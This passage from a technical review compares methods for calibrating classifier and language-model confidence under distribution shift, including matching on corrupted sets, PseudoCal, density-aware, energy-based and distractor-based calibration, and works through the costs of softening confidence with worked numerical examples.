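| Temperature, matched set | 2.93 | 10.71 | 14.32 | 17.21 |
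| CPCS | 4.80 | 38.79 | 13.89 | 22.35 |
| TransCal | 6.23 | 52.24 | 11.25 | 27.23 |

On ImageNet-V2 the shift was so mild that a temperature fitted on clean data was close to right, and the three temperature methods hardly differed. ImageNet-Sketch is the best evidence for matching. Pooling barely improved on the clean fit there, while matching cut the error by a third. Drawings are very different from photographs, so a temperature that also has to suit clean and lightly pixelated photographs is too low for drawings. This result comes from one network on one dataset, and an error of 10.71% is large.

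On Office-Home, matching did worse on average than ordinary temperature scaling. On VisDA, matching beat ordinary temperature scaling, but pooling did even better on five of the six networks.

The likely reason is that the Office-Home and VisDA networks, unlike the ImageNet ones, had already been trained on images from the new domain. They had gone through domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled images from the new domain alongside labelled ones from the old. For Office-Home, Salvador and colleagues used a method called CDAN, which trains the network until a second network cannot identify an image's domain from the first network's internal features. That can easily make the network as confident on new images as on old ones, whether or not its answers are right.

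The individual Office-Home results fit this explanation. In four of the twelve transfers, the matched method has the same ECE as ordinary temperature scaling to two decimal places, so it almost certainly chose the clean set. One of the four is the transfer from art to clip art, where the network was badly miscalibrated, with an ECE of 28.08%, but this did not show in its average confidence.

### Why equal confidence need not mean equal accuracy

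Matching assumes that if the model is equally confident on two sets, it is also equally accurate on them. For networks that meet a shift unprepared, there is good evidence that this is roughly true. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tried to predict the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers on new images without labels. Average confidence alone is too optimistic an estimate, because the networks are usually overconfident, but much of that optimism cancels out when one compares two datasets:

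$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} \approx \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} - (\text{confidence}_{\text{old}} - \text{confidence}_{\text{new}})$$

In the invented example, confidence fell by 13 points, from 90% to 77%, so this formula predicts that accuracy fell from 85% to 72%. Accuracy can fall faster than confidence, as it does in the table. Guillory and colleagues therefore also fitted a line relating the two drops on synthetic corruptions, then used it to predict accuracy on natural shifts. Their method is very similar to Salvador and colleagues' but uses a line instead of six stored sets.

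The line reduced prediction error on natural shifts by 46% compared with the other methods they tried. Several of those methods, which measured how far the network's internal features had moved, did well on unfamiliar synthetic corruptions but failed on natural shifts. So a drop in confidence on corrupted images does carry some information about photographs and drawings that haven't been synthetically corrupted.

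The assumption fails when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose the network in the invented example looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. At the hospital that supplied its training data, the intensive care ward's machine prints a small mark on each scan, and the network has learned to treat the mark as a sign of pneumonia. At a second hospital, every machine prints the mark. The network reports pneumonia on every scan with 90% confidence, but only 40% of the patients have it. Matching selects the clean set because average confidence on that set is also 90%. A temperature of 1.2 then lowers confidence to about 85%, which is still 45 points too high. Collecting more unlabelled scans would not help, since average confidence would stay at 90%.

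The opposite error is possible too. If a new machine produces darker scans, the network might average 68% confidence and still be right 85% of the time. Matching would then choose level 4 and lower its confidence to around 48%.

A mixed batch causes another problem. If half the scans are like the clean set and half are like level 5, average confidence is 75%, so the batch is matched to level 3. Level 3's temperature of 1.7 is too high for the first half and too low for the second.

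The type of corruption may matter as well. Salvador and colleagues found that it made little difference on CIFAR-10, but they note in an appendix that ImageNet may require a careful choice at high levels of corruption. This suggests that the same average confidence can correspond to different accuracies under different corruptions.

Replacing the average with a better summary would not remove the difficulty. Afrin and Shihab construct a case in which a model gives 25% confidence to half its answers and 75% to the other half. In one setting, the answers given 25% confidence are right 25% of the time, and those given 75% are right 75% of the time. In another, these accuracies are swapped. The distribution of confidence is the same in both settings, as is the overall accuracy of 50%, but the calibration error is zero in the first and 50 points in the second.

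They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled new inputs alone. For example, all the new inputs could be identical, with the answer right either 25% or 75% of the time. A method without labels receives the same data in both cases and so must report the same confidence, which is off by at least 25 points in one of them. Every label-free method therefore depends on some assumption about how the new inputs relate to the old ones.

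Moreo (2025) proved in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a calibration method can't avoid estimating accuracy altogether, at least with two classes. Perfect calibration on the new inputs would reveal the accuracy on them. Conversely, someone who could find the accuracy on any group of inputs could group them by raw score and use the accuracy at each score as the corrected confidence. This requires a separate accuracy for each score, whereas Salvador and colleagues' matching effectively estimates one for the whole batch.

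Moreo turned the proof into a calibration method. It sorts new inputs into six bins by raw score, estimates accuracy in each bin using the confidence difference of Guillory and colleagues, and draws a smooth calibration map through the estimates. Moreo tested the method on BERT and two similar language models that classified reviews as positive or negative. Each model was trained on reviews from one of three sources (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp), and the test sets shifted step by step towards another.

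The method was among the three best of more than a dozen. Overall, CPCS and TransCal did not beat Platt scaling (temperature scaling for two classes with an added constant), even though Platt scaling ignores the new inputs. They did beat it on the shift from Yelp's business reviews to film reviews, which was probably the largest. These results are encouraging for using confidence differences on text, but the task had only two possible answers, and Moreo used no corrupted text.

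Afrin and Shihab's results for language models acting as judges are less encouraging. They measured how far the distribution of the judges' confidence shifted from one task to another. After controlling for other predictors, they detected no relation between the size of this shift and how well a calibration map from the first task worked on the second. The samples were small, so they could have missed a moderate relation.

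Two correction methods that use unlabelled inputs also failed on the judges. Importance weighting changed almost nothing, because the second classifier could tell the texts of two tasks apart almost perfectly, leaving no overlap to use. A correction that assumes that only the share of right answers has changed raised average ECE to 0.439, from 0.393 with no correction. Afrin and Shihab did not test Salvador and colleagues' method of matching against corrupted sets, so these results are evidence only about related methods.

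### Building labelled examples out of the new inputs

However well the match works, Salvador and colleagues still fit on altered copies of old images. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, build the calibration data from the new images instead. They begin by splitting the loss that temperature scaling minimises into two parts:

$$\mathrm{loss}(T) = \frac{N_c}{N}\,L_c(T) + \frac{N_w}{N}\,L_w(T)$$

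Here $N_c$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers among $N$, and $L_c$ and $L_w$ are the average losses on each kind. Right answers lower the fitted temperature and wrong answers raise it. A labelled set with the same pattern of right and wrong answers as the new images should therefore give about the same temperature. If one can build such a set, the new images don't need labels.

PseudoCal builds it in four steps:

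1. Run the model on the new images and record its answers.
2. Pair up images that received different answers, and blend each pair pixel by pixel, with 65% of one image and 35% of the other.
3. Label each blend with the model's answer for the 65% image.
4. Fit a temperature on the blends, and apply it to the real new images.

For example, a blend might be 65% an image that the model classifies as a cat and 35% an image that it classifies as a dog. The blend is labeled "cat" because most of it comes from the first image. The model's prediction for the blend counts as correct if it is still "cat" and as wrong otherwise.

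Blending is essential because the labels are the model's own predictions. Without blending, the calibration set would contain no mistakes, and the fit would push every confidence towards 100%. Hu and colleagues tried this with a network that had adapted from ImageNet to sketches and classified 34.3% of them correctly. ECE rose from 34.7% to 65.7%, which is exactly the ECE of a network that is always 100% confident and right 34.3% of the time. Blending images with the same predicted label also raised ECE, to 45.5%.

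Hu and colleagues use the cluster assumption to explain why the blends' mistakes should resemble real ones. Under this assumption, images of one class form a dense cluster, and the boundaries between classes run through the sparse regions between clusters. The model probably classifies an image deep inside a cluster correctly, and blending the image probably won't change the model's answer. The model is more often wrong about an image near a boundary, and blending is more likely to change its answer.

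PseudoCal worked very well on adapted networks, where Salvador and colleagues' matching had problems. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, average ECE over six adaptation methods was 12.60% with no correction, 9.23% with a temperature fitted on the old domain, 8.76% with CPCS, the next-best method, and 2.81% with PseudoCal. PseudoCal also had the lowest average on Office-Home and VisDA, by 4.33 and 2.77 percentage points. For the network that had adapted to sketches, it reduced ECE from 34.7% to 8.4%, while a temperature fitted on the true labels gave 4.4%. Hu and colleagues did not compare PseudoCal with either of Salvador and colleagues' methods.

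One reason for caution is that the blending ratio partly determines the fitted temperature. A ratio near 100% changes few answers and gives a low temperature, while a ratio near 50% changes many and gives a high one. Hu and colleagues found that ratios between 60% and 70% worked best, but they needed labels from the new domain, which a user would not have. A ratio of 65% worked across many image tasks, which is reassuring, but nobody could know whether it was right for a different kind of data without labels.

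Their direct evidence for the cluster argument is also weaker than it looks. They checked how often the network was right on both a blend and its dominant image or wrong on both, and the rate was 61–66% on every task. On one task the network classified 80% of the images correctly, so assuming that every answer was right would have been correct 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the blends. PseudoCal needs only the overall pattern to match, though, and the low calibration errors suggest that it often does.

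PseudoCal shares a weakness with matching by average confidence. If a network places sketches of wolves deep inside its cluster for dogs, their blends will keep the label "dog" and count as right answers. This may explain the paper's worst result, which came on the same sketches with a network adapted by a different method, DINE. That network was right 22% of the time. PseudoCal only reduced its ECE from 58.9% to 47.8%, while a temperature fitted on the true labels reduced it to 5.9%. If the network was overconfident throughout, its confidence after PseudoCal still averaged about 70%.

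Hu and colleagues warn that PseudoCal may fail when the model's answers are close to random. But it also failed on this network, whose accuracy was far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues also warn that the method may not work with very few new images, may not suit data that include classes the model does not know, and can make calibration worse when the error is already small. In one group of transfers between photographs of office objects, ECE rose from 4.6% to 6.6%.

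### Later tests

Calibration still has to account for the size of a shift, even with newer networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that calibration maps improve the calibration of current image models on familiar data and under mild corruption, but can worsen it under severe shifts.

Another label-free method, from *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), uses no synthetic data. It learns a calibration map for a strong model by comparing that model's predictions with those of a weaker reference model on the same unlabelled inputs. It relies on the reference model being well calibrated on those inputs rather than on an assumption about the shift.

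In *DA-Cal*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared PseudoCal with other calibration methods on image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. They used 16 combinations of adapted network and domain shift, from computer-game streets to real ones and between microscope datasets. PseudoCal had a lower ECE than a temperature fitted on the old domain in all 16, but an ensemble did better than PseudoCal in five. PseudoCal did less well in Hu and colleagues' own segmentation test, which used networks without adaptation. On one of the two shifts in that test, its ECE was 5.7%, against 4.6% for the old-domain temperature.

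Li and colleagues' method, DA-Cal, beat PseudoCal in all 16 combinations. It trains a small extra network to set a temperature for each pixel while the main network adapts to the new domain. With one widely used segmentation network on the shift from game to real streets, ECE was 12.6% with no correction, 8.2% with PseudoCal and 5.8% with DA-Cal. Giving PseudoCal a separate temperature for each pixel lowered its ECE only to 7.6%, so most of DA-Cal's advantage must come from something else, probably its changes to how the main network trains.

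## The view that confidence should respond to each input

DA-Cal gives each pixel its own temperature, but only after training on images from the new domain. Other researchers want a correction that developers can prepare on familiar data and that still adjusts confidence separately for each input. Matching applies a single temperature to the whole batch, even when the batch is mixed. A per-input method could lower confidence on only the harder inputs, if it can identify them.

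Supporters of per-input methods object that fitting on perturbed data requires guessing which shift will occur. Tomani and colleagues make this objection in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023) and add that such a fit can harm calibration on familiar inputs. However, Christian Tomani was also the first author of the paper that proposed fitting on Gaussian noise.

Some of the criticism goes too far. The 2023 paper also faults existing methods for needing knowledge of the domain and data from several domains, but the Gaussian-noise method uses neither. Temperature scaling does cause harm on familiar inputs, but Tomani and colleagues had already found that isotonic regression largely avoids it. The objection that the method assumes a particular strength of drift is harder to dismiss, because a single temperature can only be right for one level of difficulty.

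### Distance from the training data

Density-aware calibration, the method that the 2023 paper proposes, lowers confidence on inputs that are unlike the training data. It measures this inside the network. A network processes an image in successive layers, and each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. The method works as follows:

1. Choose several layers spread through the network, such as the last layer of each block. Run the training images through the network and store their feature vectors from these layers, scaled to the same length.
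2. For a new input $x$, find the distance $s_l$ in each chosen layer $l$ from its feature vector to the $k$-th nearest stored one. For CIFAR-10, $k$ is 50. For ImageNet, the method stores only 1% of the training images, and $k$ is 10.
3. Add up the distances with a weight for each layer, plus a constant:

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, s_l$$

4. Divide the logits of $x$ by $S(x)$, which serves as that input's own temperature.
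5. Pass the result through an ordinary calibration map, such as temperature scaling.

The weights are fitted on the clean validation set alone, by minimising the squared error between the corrected probabilities and the true labels. They cannot be negative, so a larger distance never raises confidence.

In the earlier three-class example, with logits 4, 2 and 1, suppose the method uses two layers, with $w_0 = 0.5$, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$. A familiar image at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 gets a temperature of 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1, and its confidence stays at 84%. A drifted image with the same logits but distances of 0.3 and 0.6 gets a temperature of 2, and its confidence falls to 63%.

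Weights fitted on clean images can capture something about drift because even familiar data include odd examples, on which the network errs more often. But if clean images rarely lie further than 0.3 from their neighbours in the second layer, the temperature at 0.6 is an extrapolation. One of Tomani and colleagues' own results suggests that this matters. When they used more clean validation images for the fit, calibration improved on clean test images but got worse on heavily corrupted ones, which they attribute to overfitting to in-domain data.

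They tested the method on 12 image classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using clean images and 18 types of corruption at five strengths. Averaged over the 12 networks, ECE was 18.1% with no correction, 7.3% with temperature scaling and 6.1% with temperature scaling plus distances. Adding distances to ensemble temperature scaling reduced average ECE from 7.0% to 5.6%. The distances helped in 59 of the 60 pairings of a network with one of the five main calibration maps, but the gain varied widely. Adding them to ordinary temperature scaling reduced one CIFAR-100 network's ECE from 11.5% to 6.5%, but improved two other networks by 0.03 percentage points or less.

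The fitted weights were large for only a few layers, and never for the logits. Distances measured on the logits alone helped a little, but those from earlier layers helped much more. This supports the paper's claim that the logits, the only input most calibration maps use, leave out information about how far to trust an answer.

One test used unaltered photographs from the 200 ObjectNet classes that ImageNet lacks. With temperature scaling alone, one ImageNet network gave a random familiar image higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one 84.9% of the time. Adding distances raised this to 85.5%, and raised another network's figure from 78.5% to 82.8%. Roschewitz and colleagues later found mixed effects for familiar classes under natural shifts.

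The 2023 paper's tables do not compare density-aware calibration with a map fitted on noise, the method the paper criticises, so they do not show whether density-aware calibration works better. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable either, because the 2023 paper computed ECE at each strength of corruption and then averaged the results, which is a harder test than the earlier paper's pooled ECE.

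### The overall size of the logits

A per-input temperature need not use the earlier layers. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, compute one from the logits alone, using a quantity called the free energy:

$$F(z) = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The free energy depends on the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 14, 12 and 11, with 84% for the first class in both cases. The free energy is −4.17 for the first set and −14.17 for the second. If the network usually produces large logits on images it gets right and small ones on images it gets wrong, the free energy separates two answers that have equal confidence.

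Kim and Kwon argue from the training loss that confidence should respond to each input, because training lowers the energy of the correct class and raises that of the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding 10 to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not fix the overall size of the logits. Their charts are better evidence, because the logits shrank roughly in step with accuracy as CIFAR-10 images became more corrupted.

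To turn the free energy into a temperature, they first fit an ordinary temperature $T_0$ on the clean validation set. They then add outside images that belong to none of the network's classes, such as photographs of house numbers for a network that recognises animals and vehicles. Every answer on these is wrong by construction. Next they fit one bell curve to the free energies of all the right answers and another to those of all the wrong ones. The temperature for an input is

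$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(F) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(F)$$

where $P_{\text{right}}$ and $P_{\text{wrong}}$ are the heights of the two curves at the input's free energy. A squared-error fit sets $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $T_0$ is 1.5, $\theta_1$ is 2 and $\theta_2$ is 4. The input with large logits has a free energy typical of right answers, with curve heights of 0.30 and 0.05, so its temperature is 1.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.1. The input with small logits has heights of 0.05 and 0.25, so its temperature is 2.4. Both inputs started at 84% confidence. The first drops to 81% and the second to 58%.

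The formula is weak far from both bell curves, where both heights are close to zero and the temperature returns to $T_0$. An input stranger than anything in the fitting data would therefore get the ordinary clean temperature, even though a high temperature is most likely to be right for such an input. Outside images reduce this risk by widening the curve for wrong answers.

The table gives ECE in per cent on clean and corrupted images, averaged over four networks for each CIFAR dataset and two for ImageNet.

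| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.1 | 27.3 | 7.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.7 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| Energy-based, no outside images | 6.2 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Energy-based, with outside images | 5.3 | 7.7 | 5.1 |

When Kim and Kwon left out the outside images, their method kept most of its gain over temperature scaling on the two CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, its results became identical to those of temperature scaling for both networks. They used only 100 outside images for CIFAR-10 and 3,500 for ImageNet, and whether the images showed house numbers or textures made little difference.

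The gains were larger on images that had not been synthetically corrupted. On ImageNet-Sketch, the average calibration error over four networks was 21.6% with temperature scaling and 13.1% with the energy-based method. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because they fool ImageNet classifiers, the averages were 30.1% and 21.0%.

But in these comparisons, temperature scaling was not fitted on the outside images. Adding images on which the network is always wrong raises the fitted temperature, much as adding noise does, so some of the advantage may not come from adjusting each input separately. Roschewitz and colleagues fitted ordinary temperature scaling on the same outside data and found that it did at least as well.

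Kim and Kwon also compared their method with density-aware calibration, using one network per dataset. On CIFAR-10, their method's ECE was 6.0%, clearly lower than the 8.5% for the better of two density-aware combinations. The two performed about equally on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Using both methods together lowered ECE from 11.9% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100 but raised it on the other two datasets. If distances and energy captured different signs that a prediction is unreliable, combining them should help more consistently.

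### Perturbing the question at the time of use

Density-aware and energy-based calibration were both developed for image classifiers. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) instead calibrate a language model by asking it a question, asking it again with misleading hints added, and lowering its confidence if the hints sway it.

Tomani and colleagues fit a map on labelled examples that they perturb once, before the model is in use, and then apply the same map to every input. CaliDist instead perturbs each unlabelled live question and uses how the model's output changes to estimate how reliable that particular answer is. The perturbations only have to disrupt wrong answers more than right ones, so they need not resemble any future drift.

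CaliDist uses templates to write the hints, or distractors, with at least one for each option that the model did not choose. Each distractor follows one of three styles. Assertions state that an expert or Wikipedia gives that option as the answer. Probes are questions about whether the answer could be that option. The third style changes the question itself, for example by adding a note to a wrong option that it is the most likely answer.

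If the model first gives an answer with confidence $p$, and then answers $k$ distracted versions with confidences $p_1, \dots, p_k$, CaliDist computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j:\ \text{answer changed}} p_j \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j p_j\Bigr| \qquad r = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\varepsilon}$$

The first quantity, $\mu$, is high when the model often switches confidently to another answer. The second, $\delta$, is how far average confidence moves. The reliability score $r$ falls as either rises. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. CaliDist rescales $r$ to a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 10 and multiplies the original confidence by $1/(1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)})$. It fits $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the rescaling on 200 labelled examples from the same task.

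Jawad and Caragea give three examples with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, leaving out the rescaling. In each, the model starts at 90% confidence.

| Behaviour under distraction | $\mu$ | $\delta$ | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer and its confidence | 0.05 | 0 | 90% |
| Switches answers and stays confident | 0.95 | 0.05 | 24% |
| Mostly keeps its answer but loses confidence | 0.10 | 0.50 | 41% |

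The second case depends on $\delta$ being 0.05. If the model switched every time at exactly 90% confidence, $\mu$ would be 0.90 and $\delta$ would be zero, and with the paper's value of $\varepsilon$ the score would be about a billion. A model that never switched but whose confidence moved by one point would score about 100. So the formula can score a model that always switches above one that never does. A single case like this among the 200 fitting examples would also push nearly every other question close to zero on the 0–10 scale, so CaliDist would multiply almost all confidences by the same number.

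The tests covered seven tasks, including judging how two sentences relate, sorting questions by topic and solving multiple-choice algebra problems. In the table, the first three columns of figures use the probability the model assigns to its answer, and the last two use a percentage the model states in words. All figures are average ECE in per cent, with assertion-style distractors. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were tested on only three of the tasks.

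| Model | Raw probability | Temperature scaling | CaliDist | Stated confidence | CaliDist on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 18.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 7.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16.2 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 18.6 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.1 | 32.4 | 4.6 | 22.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.6 | – | 4.0 | 11.8 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | – | 4.3 | 12.7 | 13.0 |

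CaliDist has much lower calibration error than raw probability for every model, but its comparison with temperature scaling is doubtful for Qwen and Gemma. On one task, relating pairs of sentences from scientific papers, Qwen was almost 100% confident in every answer and right about 61% of the time. Raising the temperature moves confidence steadily down towards 25%, which is chance with four options, so some temperature must bring the average to 61%. Yet the paper reports an ECE of 35.5% after temperature scaling, so the fitting probably stopped at far too low a temperature. Llama and Phi provide a fairer test, and for them CaliDist roughly halved the error that remained after temperature scaling.

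Much of the improvement also comes from lowering confidence overall. Giving every Qwen answer on that task a constant 61% confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.237, compared with 0.386 for its raw confidence. CaliDist reached 0.228, only slightly better than the constant. CaliDist does add some information about individual answers. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 64% to 68% on the same task, and from 61% to 71% on sorting questions by topic.

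The paper also reports that CaliDist beat isotonic regression on two tasks with Llama, using the same 200 labelled examples. On one of them, recognising paraphrases, CaliDist had a reported ECE of 2.5%, against 4.3% for isotonic regression. But in the main results, CaliDist's ECE on that task is 7.0% with the same model and style of distractor, which is worse than isotonic regression's 4.3%.

CaliDist barely improved the calibration of stated confidence for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One reason is that its multiplier is always below 1, so it can only lower confidence. On a task that involves choosing the most likely next event, where Gemini was probably underconfident, its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 22.6%, and CaliDist left that unchanged with all three styles.

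Most of these results don't test drift, because the 200 fitting examples and the test questions came from the same dataset. In one experiment, Jawad and Caragea fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on easier tasks and applied them to harder ones. Calibration was better than with no correction, which is encouraging, but the experiment covered only a few pairs of tasks. None of the six models is among the strongest of 2026, and Jawad and Caragea leave open whether much larger models would ignore the distractors. If a model ignored them whether its answer was right or wrong, CaliDist would have no effect to measure.

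Adding distractors requires extra model calls. With one distractor per rejected option, a question with four options takes three extra calls and one with ten takes nine. For the sentence pairs from scientific papers, the original call plus three calls with distractors used about five times as many tokens as the original alone. The assertion results in the table used two distractors per option, which takes nearly twice as many tokens as using one. On that task, the second distractor lowered Llama's ECE from 8.0% to 5.8%.

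Self-consistency also uses extra calls. The model answers the same question many times with some randomness, and the share of matching answers is taken as the confidence. Jawad and Caragea used 15 calls, and on the seven tasks self-consistency was usually much worse calibrated than CaliDist. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with free answers, the result was less clear. With Llama, CaliDist had a slightly better ECE (5.5% against 6.1%), but self-consistency had a far better Brier score (0.078 against 0.141).

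### The reply from the perturbation side

A map fitted on perturbed data adds one small calculation to each answer and needs only the model's normal output. Density-aware calibration needs the hidden layers and a store of training examples, and a company that rents a language model over the internet usually has neither. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since calculating the distances to those examples raised the time per image only from 34 to 37 milliseconds in Tomani and colleagues' test. Energy-based scaling needs the logits, because converting them to probabilities discards their overall size. CaliDist works on a rented model, but it multiplies the cost of using it.

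Per-input methods can also miss a shift. In the earlier hospital example, every X-ray machine prints the mark that the network associates with pneumonia. Those scans may closely resemble the intensive care scans in the training data, so the distances could be small and the logits large. Density-aware and energy-based calibration would then leave confidence far too high. Similarly, a language model that learned a prime minister's name from thousands of documents may keep giving that name under every distractor after an election has replaced them, and CaliDist would leave its confidence high.

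Adjusting confidence for each input can also lower it when the answer is correct. Darker scans from a new machine may lie far from the training data, and density-aware calibration would then lower the network's confidence even if its predictions were still correct. A language model that tends to defer to experts may change a correct answer when given a hint that an expert disagrees. CaliDist therefore measures the model's suggestibility as well as its knowledge, and the method's 200 labelled examples can correct for suggestibility only on average.

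Afrin and Shihab's proof that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled inputs also applies here. Fitting on perturbed data relies on the perturbations making the model about as overconfident as the real shift will, while using distances, free energy or resistance to distraction relies on the link between that signal and accuracy holding after the shift. A developer could combine the two approaches by fitting the weights of density-aware calibration on both clean and perturbed images. The fit would then include large distances, so the temperature for a badly drifted image would depend less on extrapolation.

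## What softer confidence costs on familiar inputs

Fitting one calibration map on a mix of clean and perturbed data usually lowers the model's confidence on both. The lower confidence helps if drift occurs, but until then most inputs are familiar, and the model is less confident about them than it should be. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much drift occurs.

### One temperature for two kinds of input

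Take a classifier with only two classes. Its confidence depends on the difference between its two logits, called the margin $m$, and on the temperature:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

Suppose every clean input has a margin of 4 and the model gets 95% of them right. Drift lowers the margin to 3 and the accuracy to 70%. With no correction, the model is 98% confident on clean inputs and 95% confident on drifted ones. Drift therefore lowers its confidence by only 3 points but its accuracy by 25.

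For inputs that all have margin $m$ and accuracy $a$, the correct temperature is

$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

This gives 4/2.944, or 1.36, for the clean inputs and 3/0.847, or 3.54, for the drifted ones. A fit on an equal mix of the two has to settle on a single number. The negative log-likelihood is lowest where

$$4\,(p_{\text{clean}}-0.95) + 3\,(p_{\text{drifted}}-0.70) = 0$$

so the fit balances underconfidence on clean inputs against overconfidence on drifted ones, with each error weighted by its margin. The solution is a temperature of about 2.10.

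| Data used for the fit | Temperature | Confidence on clean inputs (95% right) | Confidence on drifted inputs (70% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Clean only | 1.36 | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Equal mix | 2.10 | 87.0% | 80.6% |
| Drifted only | 3.54 | 75.6% | 70.0% |

The temperature fitted on the equal mix leaves confidence 8 points too low on clean inputs and 11 points too high on drifted ones. With the temperature fitted on clean inputs alone, confidence was exactly right on clean inputs and 20 points too high on drifted ones.

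### When softening pays

Log loss puts the two errors on one scale. The table compares the clean fit with the equal mix.

| Temperature | Log loss on clean inputs | Log loss on drifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 0.1985 | 0.7668 |
| 2.10 | 0.2342 | 0.6432 |

Softening adds 0.0357 to the loss on each clean input and subtracts 0.1236 from the loss on each drifted one. If a share $f$ of the traffic is drifted, softening pays when

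$$0.1236\,f > 0.0357\,(1-f), \quad \text{that is, when } f > \frac{0.0357}{0.1593} \approx 22\%$$

Softening confidence raises the average loss from 0.255 to 0.275 if 10% of inputs have drifted, but lowers it from 0.483 to 0.439 if 50% have.

The break-even point also depends on the score. It is 18% with the Brier score, but rises to 46% if one measures the gap between confidence and accuracy separately on clean and drifted inputs and averages the two, as ECE does within its bins. Log loss and the Brier score penalise large errors disproportionately, so halving a 20-point error improves them much more than creating an 8-point error worsens them. ECE weights each point of error equally. Two developers could therefore disagree about the same temperature on the same data if one uses ECE and the other log loss.

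### The mix as a forecast

The developer can choose any share of drifted examples, not just half, and each share gives a different temperature. The last column shows how much of the real traffic must be drifted before that temperature has a lower log loss than the one fitted on clean data.

| Drifted share in the fit | Temperature | Clean confidence | Drifted confidence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
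| 10% | 1.50 | 93.5% | 88.1% | 5% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 91.2% | 85.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 2.10 | 87.0% | 80.6% | 22% |
| 75% | 2.63 | 82.0% | 75.8% | 34% |
| 100% | 3.54 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 47% |

The break-even share of drifted inputs is always a little under half the share used in the fit. Log loss rises at a similar rate on either side of the best temperature, so a fit for 50% drift beats a fit for no drift roughly when the true share is closer to 50% than to zero. A developer can therefore overestimate the share by a factor of nearly two and still get lower log loss than by fitting for no drift.

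Choosing the mix therefore amounts to forecasting drift. Only one of the ten equally weighted copies in Tomani and colleagues' noisy pool is practically clean. Taken literally, this is a forecast that only a tenth of future inputs will be familiar. A developer who expects nine in ten to be familiar could give the clean copy nine-tenths of the weight. Roschewitz and colleagues used a much milder mix, adding one unrelated image for every ten validation images, but even this often improved calibration under shift while worsening it on familiar images.

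Developers can sometimes use records to estimate how often inputs will be degraded. *Beyond Accuracy* tested a Gaussian process as a softer alternative to the usual last layer on satellite images. A Gaussian process takes account of many last layers that would fit the training data about equally well. It roughly halved ECE under heavy simulated cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. If ECE under heavy cloud fell from 0.4 to 0.2, for example, the Gaussian process would have the lower average ECE once more than about 26% of images were heavily clouded and the rest were clean. A satellite operator can look up how often a region is that cloudy, but someone running a hospital model has no similar records for next year's scanners.

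A program that creates the perturbations itself doesn't need to forecast them. For example, some tools explain a model's answer by hiding parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) proposes grouping these inputs by the share hidden and fitting a separate temperature for each group, which works because the tool controls how much it hides. In the example above, this would mean using 1.36 for clean inputs and 3.54 for drifted ones. With natural drift, a developer would have to estimate which kind of input the model has received, as Salvador and colleagues do from average confidence.

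### Thresholds and coverage

Suppose the two-class model answers only when its confidence is at least 0.9 and passes all other questions to a person. At a temperature of 1.36, its confidence is 0.95 on clean inputs and just over 0.90 on drifted ones, so it answers every question. Raising the temperature to 2.10 lowers these confidences to 0.87 and 0.81, so the model passes every question to a person, including the clean ones that it would get right 95% of the time. This happens as soon as the developer installs the new temperature, even if no input has changed.

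This could help or hurt, depending on the share of questions that are drifted. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, so a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −9. Answering a clean question then scores 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5 on average, and answering a drifted one scores −2. With a drifted share $f$, the old temperature scores $0.5(1-f) - 2f$ per question, and the new one scores zero because the model abstains. Abstaining is better only if more than 20% of questions are drifted.

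Both are worse than answering the clean questions and withholding answers to the drifted ones, which earns $0.5(1-f)$. The developer can get this result with either temperature, by setting the threshold to 0.92 for the old one or 0.85 for the new one.

This works because confidence in a two-class model rises with the margin at every temperature, so changing the temperature never changes the order of the inputs. Requiring a confidence of at least $c$ is the same as requiring a margin of at least

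$$m \ge T\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$
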